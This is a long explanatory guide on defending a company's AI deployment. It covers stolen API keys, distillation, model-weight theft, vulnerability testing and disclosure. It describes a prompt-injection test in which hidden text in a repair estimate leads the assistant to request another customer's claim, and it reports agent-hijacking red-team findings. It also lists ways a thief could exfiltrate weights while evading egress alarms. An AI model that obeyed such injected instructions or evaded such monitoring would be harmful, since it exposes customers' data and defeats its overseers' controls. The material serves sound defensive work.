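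To judge the result, Marlpit set a limit of ten minutes for cutting the gateway off from the network. The AI agent that attacked AWS's decoy server began using stolen credentials within seconds but took almost 13 minutes to finish. No analyst could have prevented the first theft, but one who responded within ten minutes could have interrupted the rest of the attack.

| Time since the shell opened | Tuesday, 2 p.m. | Sunday, 3 a.m. | Sunday, 3 a.m., after changes |
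|---|---|---|---|
| Record reaches the central store | 15 seconds | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Rule raises an alert | 1 minute | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| A person opens the alert | 5 minutes | 5 hours 40 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Gateway is cut off | 9 minutes | 5 hours 55 minutes | 2 minutes |

On the first Sunday, the alert went to an email address that analysts checked only during the day. Marlpit now sends alerts for the four outcomes to the phone of whoever is on duty, and calls a second person if the first doesn't respond within five minutes. If a shell and a credential read occur together on the gateway, the system cuts off the gateway automatically. A false alarm would leave claims staff without the assistant, so the team limited the automatic response to this combination, which had not occurred by accident in the previous three months.

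The team repeats the test every quarter with a different technique from its list of 30. For attacks on the assistant itself, the team plans to use MITRE's ready-made exercises. Cunningham and Dotter say that the first exercises imitate prompt injection against company chatbots and that MITRE plans to release the code publicly.

In the last part of the test, the engineer copied the one provider key that works outside Marlpit's network and used it from her home computer. No alarm went off, because the request went directly to the provider and Marlpit had no record of it.

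## Detecting stolen access and model theft

The provider had no reason to question the request that Marlpit's engineer sent from home with the copied key, because the key was genuine and Marlpit would have paid the bill. To catch a thief who holds a valid key, the company has to look at how the thief uses it, including the time, place, model and cost.

### How criminals resell stolen access

Sysdig, a security company, coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024. The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover 'LLMjacking' Scheme Targeting Cloud-Hosted AI Models* (2024) describes a script the attackers used to check stolen keys for several model providers and find out what each key allowed. The script worked with a reverse proxy, a server that uses the stolen key to pass a customer's request to the provider. The customer never sees the key, so a seller can sell access to the same key many times.

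An early legal case concerned a group Microsoft calls Storm-2139. According to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using customers' keys to its Azure OpenAI service to produce forbidden content, including thousands of harmful images. The group had collected the keys from public websites. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people that December and seized a website the group relied on.

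Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) announced an amended complaint against the main developers of Storm-2139's tools. Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation* reports that the complaint named four people, in Iran, Vietnam, Hong Kong and the UK. Microsoft alleges in the civil suit that "creators" wrote tools for getting around the service's safety measures, "providers" adapted and sold them, and "users" made images with them, including sexual images of celebrities. A stolen key can do more than run up a bill, because the provider's records will link whatever the thief makes to the victim's account.

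The trade has grown since then. Help Net Security reports that Google's researchers found some groups breaking into companies while others ran "LLM Mixers", services that pool and resell stolen access. One of them, Jet Night, charged about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it claimed were the most advanced models, compared with $100 to $250 for a legitimate subscription. Google thinks the service could profit only by using stolen keys. Average prices for AI accounts on underground forums more than doubled in 2026, according to Google research described in Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026).

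A company's keys can also leak from a supplier. Railway hosts applications for developers, who store passwords and keys with it as environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it runs. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* reports that an attacker broke in on 20 October 2026 through an unknown flaw in the machines that build customers' software, and eventually reached a credential that could decrypt these settings. Railway removed the attacker the next day.

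Railway's report on the breach confirms that the attacker was after AI keys. The company's database logs recorded searches for variables whose names matched those of AI provider keys. Railway estimates the unauthorised use at $740,000 and says the attacker decrypted the settings of at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Amazon and Google have begun to refund customers, while OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models, is keeping its no-refund policy. Railway has promised to cover what providers don't refund.

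At least 14 platforms of this kind reported security incidents between October and early November, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Wiz, which compiled the list, found no common vulnerability and too little evidence to blame a single group.

### What misuse of a valid key looks like

Wiz traced two companies' keys after one of these breaches. In both cases, somebody tested the key with a single request within 30 minutes of the theft, from a home internet address being used to test several organisations' keys at once. The first key then received 14 to 120 calls a day, probably to check that it still worked. Starting on the fourth day, it received about 800,000 calls in 30 hours. The second key was used again after seven days, when resellers apparently had it, and about 1.7 million calls came from a single address in 13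 hours.

Both owners therefore had several days to replace the key before the expensive use began. Two cases are too few to establish how often thieves wait, and some don't. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* describes a May 2026 attack that the security vendor CrowdStrike investigated. Nearly 200,000 requests arrived in the first two minutes, and only the provider's rate limit slowed them down.

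| Signal | Harmless cause | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| New location | Staff travel; a company moves a server | The thief rents an address in the victim's country, or the provider doesn't show customers the address |
| New model | A developer tries a new release | The thief uses the victim's usual model |
| Sudden spend | A large batch job | The thief stays below the limit |
| Unusual hours | Overnight jobs | The thief works in the victim's office hours |
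| Change to the account, such as a new key or service | Planned work by an administrator | The thief needs no change |

The last signal deserves the most attention because harmless changes are rare and easy to confirm with a colleague. In several of the incidents that Google's Mandiant team investigated, the victim's AI services were off until the intruder turned them on. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* (2026) describes another intruder who applied for a larger GPU allowance in the victim's name. A company that doesn't use a service can raise an alarm the first time anyone enables it.

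Intruders also watch their victims. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google on an intruder who kept creating and deleting accounts to get around rate limits, while checking the billing page to see how much the victim had spent. The attackers Sysdig described looked up their victims' logging settings, probably to avoid leaving a record of their prompts. Marlpit treats any change to logging, spending caps or billing contacts as urgent.

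### Building a spending alarm

Marlpit began with the provider key that works from any network. The company normally spends about $20 an hour through this key between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. on working days, and almost nothing at other times. The alarm goes off if spending over the last 60 minutes exceeds a limit.

The alarm tracks spending because the number of requests doesn't reliably indicate cost. Jet Night's supplier made just over 500,000 calls that cost the victim nearly $1 million, or almost $2 each. The two thefts that Wiz traced cost more than $100,000 in total, or roughly 4 cents a call.

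If normal use costs *b* dollars an hour, the limit is *L* and a thief spends *r* dollars an hour, total spending crosses the limit (*L* − *b*) / *r* hours after the theft starts. This holds only if it does so within an hour, since after that the oldest spending drops out of the total. The table uses three rates of theft. The middle one is the average for Wiz's two cases during their 43 hours of mass use, and the highest is based on the Jet Night case, which lasted just under eight hours. The false alarms come from replaying 90 days of Marlpit's invented bills.

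| Hourly limit | False alarms in 90 days | Theft of $50 an hour | $2,300 an hour | $125,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 58 | 24 minutes | 31 seconds | Under 1 second |
| $100 | 6 | Never | 2 minutes | 2 seconds |
| $400 | 0 | Never | 10 minutes | 11 seconds |

A low limit catches slow thefts but produces a false alarm about every working day. Marlpit chose a limit of $100 for office hours and $10 for nights and weekends. The $10 limit catches a $50-an-hour theft in about 12 minutes and would have caused two false alarms in the same 90 days.

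The choice of limit hardly matters for a fast theft, because the provider updates its usage figures only every 15 minutes. At $125,000 an hour, a thief could spend $31,250 before the alarm received any data, and another $20,800 if an analyst took ten minutes to respond. No alarm that depends on those figures can prevent this, so Marlpit also relies on its $6,000 monthly spending cap. The thief would reach the cap in under three minutes if the provider enforced it immediately. Marlpit would then lose access to that provider, and the gateway would send general questions to the other one.

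Spending alarms work in practice. In October 2026, attackers stole keys from OpenCode, which makes a coding agent. Financiarul's *Breșa OpenCode a adus unor utilizatori taxări de peste 1.000 de dolari* (2026) reports that a developer received alerts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google before going to bed. But a spending alarm would miss the test calls that Wiz observed, which cost almost nothing. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) reports a warning from the security firm Safeguard that a key isn't necessarily safe just because it has shown no suspicious use.

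Marlpit found a better way to catch small tests. Every legitimate request passes through the gateway, so the number of requests the provider bills for should match the gateway's log. Once a day, a program compares the two and raises an alarm if the provider counted at least five more requests than the gateway logged. Retries and requests around midnight cause small differences, which led to three false alarms in 90 days.

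The engineer then repeated her test from home, sending 14 requests, the lowest daily number in Wiz's first case. The comparison found them the next morning. It would have missed a single test call, and it can't detect a stolen virtual key, because requests made with a virtual key pass through the gateway. For virtual keys, Marlpit applies the signals in the table above to each application separately.

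### Copying a model through its answers

Some buyers of stolen access may want it for distillation, to train a model of their own, known as the student, on the answers. For a prompt *x* and an answer made of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights to increase the product

p(*y*₁ | *x*) × p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × …

which is the probability that the student would write the same answer. The student learns only what the answers reveal. Answers that include the steps of the model's reasoning are more useful because the student can learn the method as well as the result.

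Companies legitimately distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but providers object when someone uses the technique to copy their models against the terms of service. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model on its outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with its Claude models. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and outsiders can't check its records.

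Those figures come to about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy developer could reach in a few days, so a limit on each account would have missed most of the copying. Anthropic said it connected the accounts through shared internet addresses and other details of the requests. It also described a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests.

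Heavy legitimate use can look much more suspicious than any one of those accounts. Marlpit once tested a new search index by sending a provider 40,000 similar, program-generated questions over a weekend. A provider that cut off customers for sending repetitive prompts at high speed would have cut off Marlpit. Anthropic's write-up gives no false-alarm rate, and nobody can count the copiers that a provider never noticed, so the published figures can't show how well detection separates copying from ordinary use.

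Stolen keys make copying even harder to detect, because it appears to come from established customers with a normal payment history. It is uncertain whether the keys stolen in October 2026 were used for distillation. OpenCode called its breach part of "a large-scale distillation attack". Railway suspects that somebody sold its customers' keys for distillation, but it hasn't established whether the attacker ran the resale services involved. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert objected to extending the term distillation to the theft of API keys, and said it was unclear how such a high volume of requests related to training. Resale to ordinary users is at least as plausible an explanation. In CrowdStrike's case, many of the requests appeared to come from a reseller's customers.

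### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without paying the provider or following its rules. But the weights are a large file, which takes time to move. Transferring a terabyte takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit a second and about 9.3 days at 10 megabits a second.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
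| A very large model | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| Marlpit's fine-tuned model | 60 gigabytes | 8 minutes | 13.3 hours |
| An adapter, a small set of extra weights added in fine-tuning | 200 megabytes | 1.6 seconds | 2 minutes 40 seconds |

An egress cap limits how fast data can leave a network, which gives defenders time to notice a theft, but it only helps if someone is watching. A cap of 10 megabits a second still lets 108 gigabytes out in a day, more than enough for Marlpit's whole model. Marlpit therefore added an alarm for any AI server that sends more than 1 gigabyte to outside addresses in a day, several times the normal amount. At the capped speed, the alarm would go off after about 13 minutes.

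A thief could copy Marlpit's model in about two months by staying just below that limit. A one-terabyte model would take nearly three years, so the combination protects large models much better than small ones. Thieves can also shrink the file to a quarter of its size by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, with some loss of quality. If the base model is public, they need only the changes that fine-tuning made. They could also split the file between several routes, or hide it in traffic to a destination the company has approved.

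Other thefts bypass the capped connection. Someone who controls a cloud account may be able to copy stored files straight to another account with the same cloud company. An employee or customer with permission to download the weights can pass them on. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of one of the company's models.

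Marlpit gets an earlier warning from its storage records. Only two programs need to read the model file: the inference server when it starts, and the build pipeline when it delivers a new version. Any other attempt to read or share the file raises an alarm before much of it has been copied out.

There is less public evidence of model weight theft than of key theft. Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, reported that the intruder in its October breach used internal credentials to read environment variables. The company said it found no sign of access to models or training data. But Google says state spies and data thieves do seek companies' own models and training data, according to ITmedia.

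Leading laboratories have more to lose than Marlpit, and several have published commitments to protect their weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research institute RAND, sets out five security levels, from a first that should stop amateurs to a fifth that should withstand the most capable states' highest-priority operations. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommends levels from this scale, with higher ones for models that could automate AI research. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 requires stronger security controls once a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability.

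Anthropic gave more detail in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under what it calls its ASL-3 standard. It described more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and an early version of an egress cap. It expected eventually to set the cap so low that even a thief deep inside its systems would struggle to remove the weights before someone noticed. Anthropic aimed the standard mainly at capable criminals and other non-state groups, and didn't promise that it would stop a government that targeted the company. The laboratories write and revise these commitments themselves, and outsiders can verify little of what they do, so a customer who relies on a commitment should check the current version and ask who has audited it.

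### The privacy cost of keeping prompts

Stored prompts and answers would help investigators see what a thief did with a stolen key, but they also contain customers' medical details and employees' private questions. The longer a company keeps them, the more there is for an intruder to steal or curious colleagues to read. European data protection law requires a company to keep only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and to delete the data when that purpose ends.

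Marlpit does not need most of the text for detection. The spending alarm, the comparison with the provider's records and all five signals in the earlier table use only details about the request. Investigators need the text for narrower questions, such as whether an intruder saw a particular customer's records or used the company's account to make illegal images.

| Compromise | What it protects | What the company gives up |
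|---|---|---|
| Delete the text early and keep the request details | Limits how much an intruder can read | Text from a theft that someone discovers late |
| Remove names and numbers before storage | Hides the most obvious personal details | Some evidence; unusual details may still identify a person |
| Store a topic label instead of the text | Keeps almost nothing private | Any chance to check a wrong label |
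| Save the text only after an alarm | Leaves ordinary use unrecorded | Everything before the alarm |
| Encrypt the text and require two people to open it | Stops casual reading | Time at the start of an investigation |

Marlpit combined the first and last of these. It already deleted text after seven days and kept the request details for a year. Wiz's second case is a fair test of that choice, because the mass use began seven days after the first test call. If the thief had used one of Marlpit's virtual keys, the text of the test call would have been about to be deleted when the alarm went off, but Marlpit would still have had its time, model and key. The team considered keeping text for 30 days but decided the extra evidence didn't justify storing four times as many medical details. If an alarm goes off, an analyst can stop the deletion for the affected key only.

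To read stored text, an analyst must give a reason and get a second person's approval. The company's data protection officer reviews the reasons every month. Marlpit also told staff what it records, because some had assumed their questions to the assistant were private.

These rules don't cover the text that Marlpit's two outside providers hold. A provider that keeps prompts for a while can use them to investigate abuse of a stolen key, but anyone who breaks into the provider could read them. Marlpit asked both providers to keep no text. One agreed, but warned that it then couldn't tell Marlpit what a thief had asked.

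## Finding and reporting vulnerabilities

Marlpit's alarms go off only after someone has exploited a weakness. To find weaknesses first, the security team tests its AI systems every quarter and before any major change. The team can usually reproduce a flaw in code exactly. For example, a damaged PDF that crashes the document reader today will crash it again tomorrow. A flaw in a model's behaviour appears only some of the time, because the inference server picks each token partly at random and a small change in wording can change the answer. One failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a model can resist that attack.

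### Searching the code

Dependency scanning is the cheapest method. A scanner compares the package names and versions in a bill of materials with public lists of known vulnerabilities. It can't find a flaw that nobody has reported, and it often can't determine whether Marlpit uses the vulnerable part of a package.

Code reviewers can find new flaws by following data from each point where an outsider can supply it to each point where it could do harm. In the claims-lookup tool, that path runs from the model's output to the claims database, so reviewers check that the tool verifies the handler's permissions before it fetches anything. Static analysers, which examine source code without running it, automate some of this work.

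Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of malformed inputs and recording which ones crash it. Many fuzzers also track which parts of the code each input reaches. They keep the inputs that reach new parts and alter them further, so the search gradually reaches more of the code. Marlpit fuzzed the open-source library that extracts text from customers' PDFs. After 31 hours, one damaged file made the library write outside the memory reserved for it, a kind of flaw that sometimes allows remote code execution.

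Configuration checks look for unsafe settings, such as a public address or an example password, which the other three methods can miss.

No combination of methods finds every vulnerability. The open-source program curl, which transfers data over networks, has billions of installations. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) lists the project's defences, including human reviews, outside audits, continuous fuzzing and AI code analysers, but Stenberg, curl's lead developer, still receives valid reports of new flaws.

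### Testing how a model behaves

In red teaming, people attack a system as an adversary would and adjust their approach after each attempt. They can find attacks nobody had thought of, but the results depend on their skill and access. The UK AI Security Institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. OpenAI had given the testers unusual access, including versions of the models trained to help without the usual refusals.

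Automated prompt tests run a fixed set of prompts many times and score the answers with a program or a second model. They are useful for comparing two versions of a system, but a model that resists every attack in the set may still fail against a new one.

Tests of the whole agent cover the model, its tools and the code that connects them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent this way and found two new vulnerabilities. The testers could remotely control a user's session and impersonate the user by combining ordinary software flaws with instructions that hijacked the agent. Testing only the model or scanning only the code would have missed part of this attack. Burges Salmon reports that the attack worked about half the time and that OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

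### Reporting a failure as a rate

Marlpit tested a copy of its assistant that held only invented claims. The team wrote ten versions of a repair estimate, each with a hidden instruction to fetch another customer's claim, and ran each version 20 times, using a new conversation each time. A trial counted as a failure if the model requested the other claim, even if the lookup tool refused to supply it. The model failed in 12 of the 200 trials, or 6%.

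Another 200 trials would probably give a slightly different number, so the report also needs an interval. For *k* failures in *n* trials, with *p* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson 95% interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For Marlpit's test, this gives 3.5% to 10.2%. The report also includes the model version, its settings, the available tools and the definition of a failure, so that others can repeat the test.

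The formula assumes that the trials are independent and equally likely to fail, which they were not. One version of the estimate caused 11 of the 12 failures, and 55% of its 20 trials failed, with an interval of 34% to 74%. An attacker who discovered this would use that version every time, so Marlpit reports each version separately.

The team then changed the assistant's standing instructions and ran the worst version another 200 times, with no failures. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

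(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which makes the bound about 3/*n*.

| Trials without a failure | Bound from 3/*n* | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.49% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% |

Marlpit's clean run is therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.5%. At that rate, an attacker who sent the same estimate 50 times would have a 53% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.985⁵⁰).

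The bound applies only to the estimate the team tested. An attacker who adapts will rewrite the text until something works, so the next attempt is not a random draw from the earlier ones. Even 200,000 clean trials of the old estimate would be weak evidence about a new one. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reports that AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, although the safeguards had improved.

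After the clean run, Marlpit gave a tester two days to get past the new instructions. On her 47th attempt, the model requested the other customer's claim. The lookup tool blocked the request because the handler hadn't approved it. Ordinary code does this blocking, and the team can check it by reading the code and trying a few forbidden claim numbers.

### What developers of AI projects report

*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examines the security problems developers discuss in public, whereas published lists of AI risks draw heavily on theory and laboratory attacks. The researchers collected about 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face and linked GitHub projects, starting from a list of models made in January 2025. Only about 1% contained an obvious security keyword, so they trained a small language model to find security discussions without one. This brought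 the number identified as security-related to 312,868, or 14%. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, about 13% of the posts the model had picked were not about security.

They then read 753 genuine security discussions and labelled each problem and proposed solution, identifying 32 types of problem and 24 types of solution. A discussion could have several labels.

| Theme | Problems | Solutions | Largest group of problems |
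|---|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 369 | Incompatible files, frameworks or machines (325) |
| External tools and services | 339 | 289 | Unsafe or outdated packages (201) |
| Model | 164 | 33 | Harmful or uncontrolled output (101) |
| Data | 77 | 6 | Exposed data (48) |

Solutions were rare for models and even rarer for data, where only five of the 753 discussions contained any. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that developers treat models as black boxes and work around their flaws, for example by rewording prompts.

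These counts can't be used to calculate the share of problems that were fixed, because a solution listed under one theme could address a problem in another. For example, developers proposed stricter input checks in the software to stop manipulated images from deceiving a model. The solutions also include suggestions that nobody may have tried, so the share of problems with a working fix is probably lower than one would calculate from the table.

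Software problems predominate partly because the study uses a broad definition of security that includes accidental crashes. The study also covers only open-source projects. Still, it shows that little of this activity reaches official records, since only 320 of the 312,868 discussions had a link to a CVE.

### Whom to tell

Under coordinated disclosure, the usual practice for software, the finder of a flaw reports it privately and gives the vendor time to fix it before publishing. Machine learning researchers have often published attacks without warning anyone. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) predicted that the two practices would conflict if someone posted an attack on a widely used product and the flaw received a CVE overnight.

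The private period before a flaw is announced may also protect users less than it used to. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn public clues about an unannounced flaw into a working exploit. He wants projects to patch and release faster.

Marlpit reports each flaw to whoever can fix it.

| Marlpit's finding | Whom it told | Likely to earn a CVE? |
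|---|---|---|
| The PDF library writes outside its reserved memory | The library's maintainers, privately | Yes |
| The lookup tool's error messages contain customers' names | Its own engineers | No; only Marlpit uses the tool |
| The self-hosted model obeys hidden instructions in a repair estimate | The base model's publisher | Probably not |
| The same estimate works on an outside provider's model | That provider | Probably not |

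*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% offered no way to report a vulnerability. Only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks.

### Why model flaws rarely get a CVE

A CVE describes a weakness in a product that breaks a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. For models, NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes also checking whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that broke such a guarantee, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it.

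NVIDIA thinks a model itself should almost never get a CVE. A model that obeys a hidden instruction is still predicting text as designed, and other models have the same weakness. NVIDIA would instead assign the CVE to the application that failed to control access or check the input, or to the framework if loading a model file runs malicious code. The one possible exception is a model with a deliberately planted backdoor, because users could identify those particular weights and stop using them.

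NVIDIA publishes models, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the argument is sound for weaknesses that all models share. It is less convincing when one version of a model fails far more often than another. Marlpit would want to know about that difference before choosing a version, and a public identifier would help it find the information.

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes a separate list for such cases, called Common Flaws and Exposures. The paper could cite only two CVEs for machine learning systems. One of its authors later acknowledged on AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* page that the paper leaves out the drawbacks of the process, mostly because the process was untested.

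### Bounties and a common reporting form

Bounty programmes pay people who report flaws, but each limits the reports it accepts. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 channels for reporting AI flaws, including bounty programmes and public databases. Company programmes accept reports only about the company's own systems, and most cover only security vulnerabilities. Google, for example, defines four kinds of prompt attack but covers only three in its bounty programme, and sends reports of forbidden content elsewhere.

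Some programmes also pay for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre thought such programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic could be useful. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that researchers still lack a safe and reliable way to report what they find.

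Flaws that affect several companies are harder to report. Longpre and colleagues found that the 12 reporting forms they examined asked for between 7 and 53 pieces of information and sorted flaws in incompatible ways. Only three allowed anonymous reports. They found little sign that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw, so the finder had to notify each company separately.

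FLARE-AI is an open-source form that Longpre and colleagues designed after consulting 49 experts. Following a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, it accepts every kind of flaw, including harmful behaviour that involves no attacker. It starts with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone misuse it deliberately?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material? If so, the form directs the user to the proper authorities and accepts no files, because merely possessing the evidence may be a crime.

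The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows only the questions that fit the user's earlier answers. It then produces a machine-readable report that the user can send to several developers, databases and security agencies at once.

FLARE-AI's designers list several objections to it. A central service that handles details of unpatched flaws could attract attackers, so FLARE-AI stores no reports by default. Small developers may not have the staff to connect their systems to it. People also disagree about which model behaviour counts as a flaw, and accepting every report doesn't resolve that disagreement. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. It could also add to the workload of people who already receive too many reports.

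### What AI models find in real software

AI models now find real flaws in well-tested software, but they report far more flaws than have been confirmed. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* describes how Anthropic's Mythos model scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* describes how more than 100 AI agents worked together to search Windows for flaws.

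Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot by Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. The pilot's results up to 15 November come from 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). The last row below covers every report sent to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, whether or not the finder used AI. OpenSSL published those counts in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*.

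| Search | Raw findings | Reported to maintainers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, by June 2026 | 23,019 | 1,596, to 281 projects | 97 patched |
| GitHub and Microsoft pilot | Thousands | 99, to six projects | 55 fixed, 14 of them released |
| Microsoft's search of Windows | Not published | Microsoft's own software | 16 patched, four of them critical |
| OpenSSL, 12 months | Not applicable | Just over 400 | 43 CVEs |

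Maintainers had fixed 56% of the flaws reported in the GitHub pilot but only 6% of those from Anthropic's scan. The comparison exaggerates the pilot's advantage, because its six projects already received security funding from GitHub and maintainers may not have reached some unpatched reports yet. But the pilot also left maintainers with less work. GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicate reports. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each flaw by hand, which took about two days per project, and worked out a fix.

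Microsoft did not publish a false-alarm rate for its search of Windows. In a separate test, its scanner found all 21 flaws that engineers had planted in one unpublished driver and raised no false alarms. Under the 3/*n* rule, the scanner could still miss up to 14% of similar flaws. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones.

There is less public evidence from AISI's work on code. A brief item on Backlist, a link digest, claims that a £13,000 scan of UK government code with tools from AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre found 407 vulnerabilities. The item does not state how many of these a person confirmed.

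Maintainers' complaints have changed during 2026. The curl project stopped paying bounties at the start of February because people kept submitting AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist, some with invented evidence of a crash. By October, Stenberg said he was getting a large volume of reports that were mostly accurate. He finds AI tools very good at spotting bugs but weak at judging whether a bug endangers anyone. Each report takes his team hours to days to check, and better reports take longer because nobody can dismiss them at a glance.

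Duplicate reports add to maintainers' workload because many people run the same tools on the same code. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, called its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" for this reason, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). OpenSSL received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now gets as many as 70.

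Searching for vulnerabilities costs much less than checking the findings. Stenberg quotes an estimate from the security vendor Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost about $128,000.

Some recipients have responded by accepting fewer reports. GitHub now requires a working demonstration of the flaw and its effect. Google stopped taking submissions to its open-source bounty programme on 1 October and will reconsider it in early 2027, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*. These limits cut the number of poor reports but may also turn away people who have found a real flaw and can't demonstrate it.

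Marlpit's fuzzer saved 212 files that crashed the PDF library, and an engineer traced them all to the same mistake. She confirmed that the newest version still had it, then sent the maintainers one report with the smallest file that caused the crash, a proposed fix and a test. They replied in two days and published a corrected version, with a CVE, 17 days later. The next morning, Marlpit's dependency scanner found the old version of the library in four other systems.

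## Patching the software around the model

The scan that found the old PDF library in four more systems also found three other problems at Marlpit. The security team handles every finding in the same order. It matches the notice to the inventory, decides whether an attacker can reach the flaw, and ranks it against other work. It then puts up a temporary barrier, installs and tests the fix, and looks for signs that someone had already exploited the flaw.

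### Matching a notice and checking reach

One flaw can have two CVE numbers. In April 2026, OX Security warned that LiteLLM would run any command that a user put in the settings for a new MCP server. LiteLLM responded with a notice under CVE-2026-30623, which also covers the functions for testing such servers. The maintainers' formal advisory lists those functions as CVE-2026-42271, which affects LiteLLM 1.74.2 to 1.83.6. Marlpit therefore searches its bills of materials by package and version instead of by CVE number.

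The search also has to cover components inside other products. GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, lists Red Hat's inference server among the products affected by CVE-2026-48710, the flaw in the web framework Starlette. A company could run that server without knowing it contains Starlette.

An application can include a vulnerable component without being exposed to the flaw. The Starlette flaw matters only if an application makes security decisions using a web address that Starlette has rebuilt from the visitor's request. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-48710* rates the effect on one of its products as low because that product doesn't do this. According to Corgea's *Starlette has missing Host header validation that poisons request.url.path*, a proxy in front of the application may help, but only if it rejects or corrects the malformed part of the request.

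A judgment that attackers cannot reach a flaw may later become wrong. LiteLLM assured users in its notice that attackers without a login could not exploit the MCP problem. Five weeks after the first advisory, researchers showed that the Starlette flaw could remove the login requirement. Marlpit records the reason for each such judgment so that it can review the judgment when the reason no longer holds.

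### What the scores measure

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Raters answer fixed questions about how easy the attack is, such as whether it needs a login, and how much harm it does. In the simplest case, version 3.1 adds an impact score to an ease-of-attack score and rounds the sum up to one decimal place. CVELogic's *CVE-2026-42271* lists these scores as 5.9 and 2.8 for the LiteLLM flaw. The unrounded values, 5.87 and 2.84, add up to 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8.

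Raters disagree even about this flaw. The official CVE record contains GitHub's score of 8.7, under the newer CVSS version 4.0, and Red Hat's 8.8. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) gives 9.9, while Cybersecurity Help's *OS Command Injection in LiteLLM* (2026) rates it only medium. GitLab and Red Hat differ only on whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed program. GitLab's answer, that it does, is more realistic because a gateway holds keys to other services. None of these ratings reflects what Marlpit stores on its gateway.

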